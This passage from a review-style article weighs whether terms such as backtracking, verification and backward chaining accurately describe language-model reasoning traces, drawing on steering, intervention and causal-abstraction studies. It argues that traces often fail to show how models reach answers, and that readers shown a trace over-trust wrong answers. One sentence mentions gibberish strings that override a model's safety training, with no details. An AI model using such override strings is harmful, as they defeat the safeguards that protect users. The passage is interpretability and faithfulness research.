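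The 81.7 per cent average for swapped traces resembles the maze result mostly because the model did well on short problems. It solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 30 per cent of those with eleven and 20 per cent of those with fifteen. Always answering zero would score about 15 per cent. A trace about another problem is therefore harmless when the model can do the whole calculation internally, but it gives almost no help with calculations the model can't do that way.

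A model trained on traces with a tenth of their content shuffled never wrote a trace that passed the check, yet it did as well as the model trained on valid traces. Most of the intermediate results presumably remained readable, so a strict check can reject a trace that still contains the information needed to solve the maze.

That also affects another of Puduppully and colleagues' results. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of the correct answers from the model trained on valid traces came after an invalid trace. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses. In others, the model may have read a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value, as in the manatee and gland examples above. The check counts this as an error even though the number is correct.

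*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tests the role of intermediate results more directly. On multiplication and on problems solved by combining solutions to smaller problems, removing everything except numbers and symbols from the traces made little difference. Replacing each written number with a single special token also worked for multiplication, but less well when the numbers were large. In these tasks, the trace has to store intermediate results, but not in English sentences. *State over Tokens* (2025) draws a similar distinction between the information tokens carry from one step of computation to the next and the meaning a reader finds in them.

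## When a human term fits a model: the criteria in dispute

A model asked to solve one maze can write out a long search of a different maze and still give the correct path. Researchers disagree about what a model must do to count as "searching". Some accept a human term when it describes a useful pattern of work. Others refuse to read traces as thinking, and a third group accepts a term only when experiments show that the network performs the operation internally.

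### The cases side by side

The table compares the main experiments by the definition each one used.

| Study | Operation and definition | Claim tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Verification, backtracking and backward chaining: passages that fit a description and sample phrases | Textual | Counting labels, then training on chosen styles | Llama gained far more from later reinforcement learning |
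| Li and colleagues | All four operations: elements that GPT-4.1 finds in a transcript or trace | Textual | People and models on the same problems | Same order of frequency in both groups |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Backward chaining: climbing from the goal to its parents | Mechanistic | Swapping activations between trees | Confirmed for paths of up to five edges |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Forward chaining: deriving an unstated fact and using it | Mechanistic | Replacing "Texas" with "California" | "Austin" became "Sacramento" |
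| Lindsey and colleagues | Backward chaining: working out what the user's answer requires | Mechanistic | Weakening features, changing the suggested answer | The working followed the suggestion, in one example |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Backtracking: a change of approach | Mechanistic, but only for what causes the text | Steering | More or less of such text in three models |
| Ward and colleagues | Backtracking: words such as "wait" | Mechanistic, but only for what causes the text | Steering with a base model's signal | More such words in the distilled model, not in the base model |
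| Cui and Ye | Backtracking: a lasting change in the leading answer | Behavioural | Reading the answer after each internal repetition | Found in 32 per cent of cases |
| Qin and colleagues | Backtracking: a return to a recorded state | Behavioural | One long search against many fresh attempts | Better on Sudoku, worse on Countdown |
| Lee and colleagues | Verification: comparing a result with the target | Mechanistic | Removing attention heads | Removing three heads disabled the check |
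| Zhao and colleagues | Any step, including verification: it counts if altering it moves the answer | Behavioural | Altering numbers in the trace | Most steps had little effect |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | Search with returns: actions that a program can replay | Behavioural | Training on traces from other mazes | Paths about as good or better, with no valid traces |

The best mechanistic evidence comes from narrow tasks where the prompt contains the goal or target. The evidence for long English traces is mostly textual or behavioural.

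### Five things called backtracking

Suppose a model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and begins with 30 + 4 = 34. Researchers have used "backtracking" for at least five things that could happen next:

- The model writes that 34 won't work and changes direction. Pardinas and colleagues require a stated revision of this kind.
- It stops combining numbers and starts to factor 32, without saying that anything failed. Venhoff and colleagues' labels would include this change of approach.
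- It writes "Wait", perhaps only to add 30 and 4 again. Ward and colleagues counted such words, and so did Cheng and colleagues.
- Its most probable answer changes internally before it writes anything, as in Cui and Ye's experiment.
- It returns to the four original numbers and takes a pair it has not tried. This is the classical meaning, and the one that Qin and colleagues built into their training data.

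Xu and colleagues add a sixth use. Their "backtracking" is attention that moves from the goal towards the start, which is backward chaining.

Results about how often a model writes "wait" carry over only partly to how often it changes its approach or its answer. When Ward and colleagues steered strongly, GPT-4o labelled a smaller share of "wait" sentences as backtracking, so counting the word overstates how many changes of approach the steering vector produces. The word is linked even more weakly to a new answer, since a model wrote more when Cheng and colleagues lowered its confidence but usually kept a wrong answer.

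Qin and colleagues' result on Sudoku depends on keeping the correct work done before the mistake, so it has little bearing on a model that changes its approach by starting again, which is closer to a fresh attempt. Feng and colleagues' finding that failed attempts do harm while they remain in the text applies more widely, to any written form of backtracking, but not to Cui and Ye's model, which writes no trace.

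### The case for the shared terms

Gandhi et al. and Li et al. use the terms for patterns that serve similar functions in people and models, regardless of the mechanism. Computer science names procedures in the same way. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a method for training networks that programmers can implement in many ways. One version, Adam, specifies how the updates work, and each actual run also specifies the size of the steps. The general name is correct for all of them. "Backtracking" could likewise correctly name something that a person and a network do by different means.

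A term can also be useful before anyone knows the mechanism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that it is easier to predict a chess program's next move by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen than by describing its circuits. Saying so doesn't commit anyone to a view of what the program is really like. Gandhi and colleagues' labels are useful in this practical sense, because they led to training data that brought Llama level with Qwen, and counting tokens would not have suggested those data.

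But Li and colleagues claim more than usefulness when they place the operations on Marr's middle level, which describes a system's representations and procedures. Claims at that level need more evidence than correct answers. To say that a system chains backward, for example, we need evidence about the order of its intermediate results. Patterns of errors can provide some of that evidence, as they did for Xu and colleagues.

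Marr's levels also explain why some of the terms are easier to justify than others. Verification can be defined at the top level as accepting results that meet the criterion and rejecting those that don't, so behaviour can show that a system verifies in this sense. Forward and backward chaining can't be defined at that level, because they differ only in procedure. Backtracking is in between, since a solver that never repeats a failed choice must keep some record of its choices, but its answers alone don't show what kind of record.

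Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI makes a broader claim than either group. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), he discussed an OpenAI model that had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. He said that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could look at the chain of thought, which OpenAI had released. OpenAI had in fact released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another of its models. The rewriting may account for some of the summary's resemblance to human reasoning.

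OpenAI has not published raw traces since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic also withhold theirs. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller open models, with a few large exceptions such as DeepSeek-R1. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that failures in those models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. Successes, such as Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing model, may not carry over either. Bubeck dismissed Apple's well-known critical results as the product of a training quirk that OpenAI's models have not had since GPT-5.5. Even if he is right about which problems the models can solve, their traces may not show how they solve them.

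### Traces as text that helps the model

Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona State group, acknowledges the models' successes. "We are in wondrous times," he told Quanta Magazine. But he and his colleagues object to calling the text a model produces before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking". They prefer "intermediate tokens" or "derivational traces" because these names don't imply that a user can see the model's work.

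Kambhampati and colleagues take a narrower position than the title of their paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, suggests. They accept that some passages in a trace may mean what they appear to mean, but they argue that nothing in training requires this, so users should not judge an answer by its trace. They exempt research into how traces help the model, such as Bogdan and colleagues' work. They also exempt tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software, because that software must be able to interpret them.

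In place of reasoning, they propose that a trace is a learned addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, some added text $A$ makes the model more likely to succeed:

$$P(\text{solution} \mid T + A) > P(\text{solution} \mid T)$$

Training teaches the model to produce an $A$ that helps with each task, and people need not be able to understand it. Kambhampati and colleagues point, for example, to strings of apparent gibberish that override a model's safety training when added to a prompt. In the Quanta article, Kambhampati compares the process to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

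The maze models trained on swapped traces are the group's best evidence that a trace can help without describing the solution. Its user studies also support this: traces from DeepSeek-R1 were the most useful for training smaller models, but people rated them the least interpretable. The traces that people understood best led to less accurate models.

Another study tested how traces affect trust in answers that participants could not check themselves. People who saw a trace or a summary of one trusted the answer more, whether it was right or wrong, and were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. This is a strong reason not to present traces as evidence of correctness. It doesn't show that the checks in traces aren't real, because a real check that misses an error would mislead readers in the same way.

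The formula doesn't show that either, because it is true of any text that helps, including a correct derivation. The proposal is an alternative to the idea of a meaningful trace only if it also predicts that the trace's content doesn't matter, and that prediction fails for Puduppully and colleagues' long calculations. Kambhampati and colleagues call their proposal speculative.

### Wishful names, "aha" and imitation

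The worry about terms long predates language models. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) criticised colleagues for using "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. He advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

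We can apply his test to the experiments in the table by restating their results without the human terms. Brinkmann and colleagues found that each layer adds the parent of the node that the previous layer added, starting from the goal. A reader who knows the classical procedure would call this "backward chaining" without prompting. Gandhi and colleagues found that training on texts with patterns G1 to G4 makes later training more effective. This finding is still useful, but nobody would conclude from it that a model had tested its answer.

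Language models make the problem worse in one respect, because a model writes "let me verify this" on its own and the labeller takes the name from that text. The programmers McDermott described chose the names themselves.

Sceptics' terms need testing too. Kambhampati calls what models do "approximate retrieval", which suggests a stored item and a way of looking it up, though he offers this only as a working hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues call a step "true thinking" if altering it changes the probability of the answer enough. This measures the step's influence, so a misleading sentence could also score highly.

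Kambhampati and colleagues make a more specific argument about the "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1's training. They argue that while a person says "aha" to report a sudden internal change, a model has no such internal state, and after it writes "aha" its next step differs from the previous one only by that extra token.

Everything a standard model computes depends on its fixed weights and the text so far, but it still has internal states. It computes activations at every position, and later positions can draw on them. Kumaran and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both found internal signals of confidence that affect what a model writes later, so an "aha" could reflect something internal. These findings don't show that it does, and the timing of such words relative to internal changes differed between the models that Boppana and colleagues studied.

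Lastly, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that traces sound human because models copy cultural routines from their training text. This is a plausible account of where the words come from, but it doesn't tell us whether the model is carrying out the routine they describe. A child who copies long multiplication from a teacher is also imitating a routine, and the routine gives correct products. Qin and colleagues' small models learned to search by imitating a program, including its pattern of mistakes, and their searches solved puzzles. But in the swapped-trace experiment, models imitated the form of a search without searching the right maze.

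### What an intervention has to show

The strictest criterion accepts a term only when a change inside the network has the effect that the named procedure predicts. Geiger and colleagues express the idea with a theory called causal abstraction. Let $L$ be the network, $H$ the proposed algorithm, and $i$ a change to the network. The algorithm describes the network if

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

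for every change under consideration. Here $\omega$ translates the change into a change to the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's resulting state into a state of the algorithm. In the Countdown puzzle, swapping "8 is needed" for "6 is needed" should therefore have the same effect in the network as in a backward-chaining program.

Three conditions have been proposed for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the state must be able to be wrong. A probe can establish only the first. The third matters especially for verification, because a signal that an answer is right must be able to occur when the answer is wrong.

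This criterion has clear advantages over labels, since it makes predictions that can fail. It still leaves three problems.

#### Steering can change several things at once

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe the same kind of traces differently in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They argue that reasoning models succeed partly by simulating a conversation between different perspectives. They collected traces on 8,262 problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro label questions and answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts and reconciliations. These behaviours were much more common in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B than in comparable ordinary models, even when the researchers corrected for length.

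Gemini also estimated how many voices each trace contained. To validate these estimates, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number of speakers. Because those transcripts had several speakers, the result shows that Gemini can count voices where they exist, but it doesn't show that a trace contains any.

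The researchers then strengthened a sparse autoencoder feature in R1-Distill-Llama-8B that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". This raised accuracy on 1,024 Countdown puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent and increased all four conversational behaviours. Labelled instances of verification rose by 5.8 per trace, and those of backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining each rose by between 0.6 and 0.9.

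Kambhampati and colleagues object that such analyses are often qualitative and don't connect what the trace describes to the result. The steering experiment does make a causal connection, but it doesn't establish which description is right, because the same change increased conversation, checking and words of surprise, and any of them could have raised accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, the labelled cognitive behaviours account for about 22 per cent of the total effect. The rest could come from conversation, checks that the labeller missed, or something neither set of labels covers.

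The two descriptions may also be compatible, since one simulated voice can check another's sum. To separate them, researchers would need traces with the same checks and restarts, written once as a dialogue and once as a monologue. Kim and colleagues report that training on dialogue made later reinforcement learning faster than training on monologue. This would favour their description if the two training sets matched in everything else.

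#### A flexible translation can fit anything

The definition of causal abstraction places no limit on how complicated the translation may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a limit, almost any algorithm fits almost any network. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, keeps its inputs distinguishable at every layer, can still produce every output from every layer, and has enough room for the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.

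Sutter and colleagues' experiments went beyond the proof to networks that could not do the task. One task was completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the other person. With a powerful enough translation, they matched this algorithm almost perfectly to language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, but their activations still contained enough information about the sentence for the translation itself to carry out the algorithm.

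Simpler translations are less likely to do this. As one model learned the task, the fit of a linear translation followed the model's performance fairly closely. But even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model, and Sutter and colleagues say they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but draw a milder conclusion. They are willing to say the network implements the algorithm in such cases, but add that this may explain very little. A good explanation should predict what the system does with new inputs. If a child uses a general method to tell whether two faces match in the same way as two shapes, the child should also succeed with arrows. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this test, since a translation they evaluated failed on names it had not seen in training.

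The proof does little to weaken the best cases in the table. Brinkmann and colleagues moved the whole output of an attention head from one tree to another, and Lee and colleagues removed heads. Neither experiment used a learned translation that could have supplied the missing computation. That risk is greater for large models, where researchers often have to search for a translation before they can test anything.

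#### The test can change the mechanism

An intervention may also alter the process it is meant to measure. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in steps. For 111 + 435, the trace adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. The researchers changed a number in the trace, for example 511 to 611 before the second sum. If the model used the written number, it should have continued with 641.

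For that second sum, the model followed the altered number only 21.1 per cent of the time. This could mean that the written steps hardly matter, or that the model recognised the error and stopped relying on the altered number. To test the second explanation, the researchers forced the model to use attention patterns from undisturbed runs. It then followed the altered number 73.3 per cent of the time. With attention patterns from disturbed runs, the figure was 14.7 per cent, so fixing the attention doesn't in itself explain the increase.

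The model therefore probably relies on its written steps more in ordinary use than a simple alteration suggests. Zhao and colleagues' scores may be too low for the same reason, since they also come from small changes to numbers in the text. The size of the error is unknown. The model can do three-digit sums without any working, so it has an alternative when a written step looks wrong, but it may not have one on harder problems.

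The model relied less on a sum when it was wrong, even before writing any comment. This spoils the measurement, but it is also evidence of verification. When Kang, Musker and colleagues let the model continue freely and read 60 of the results, it had openly corrected the error in 73.3 per cent of them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model has no internal state for its exclamations to reflect.

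### What each term would need

None of this makes the terms unusable, but each of them needs its own evidence.

For *forward chaining* to apply, the model must reach an intermediate conclusion that the prompt does not state, and replacing that conclusion should change the answer to match. The Dallas example meets both conditions. A test of chaining in the fuller sense used for expert systems would need a prompt that includes irrelevant facts or rules and leaves the order of the steps open.

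*Backward chaining* needs an internal state that represents what the goal requires. Changing the goal should change that state, and changing the state should change the steps that follow. The order in which the model writes its steps doesn't reliably show whether it is chaining backward. The chain should also end in facts that the model has grounds to accept. The tree climber meets all these conditions within its limits, but the cosine example fails the last one.

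To count as *backtracking*, a change of direction should return to an earlier state and take an option still open there. In the Countdown puzzle, a model that gives up on 34 should treat 30 and 4 as available again. If someone edits the trace to show that 30 − 25 has already failed, the model should be less likely to try it next. Qin and colleagues' models learned a notation that records such returns, but none of the studies in the table shows that a large model writing ordinary English keeps track of its options in this way. For these models, "change of approach" or "expression of doubt" is usually the safer description.

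To count as *verification*, a model's response must depend on whether the result meets the criterion. The model should reject a result that fails and accept one that passes, since a model that rejected everything would also catch every inserted error. The claim should also name the criterion. Lee and colleagues' model did not check its arithmetic, so "it verified that the result matched the target" would be accurate, but "it verified its solution" would not. If the claim is about a written check, reversing the verdict in the text should also change what the model does next.
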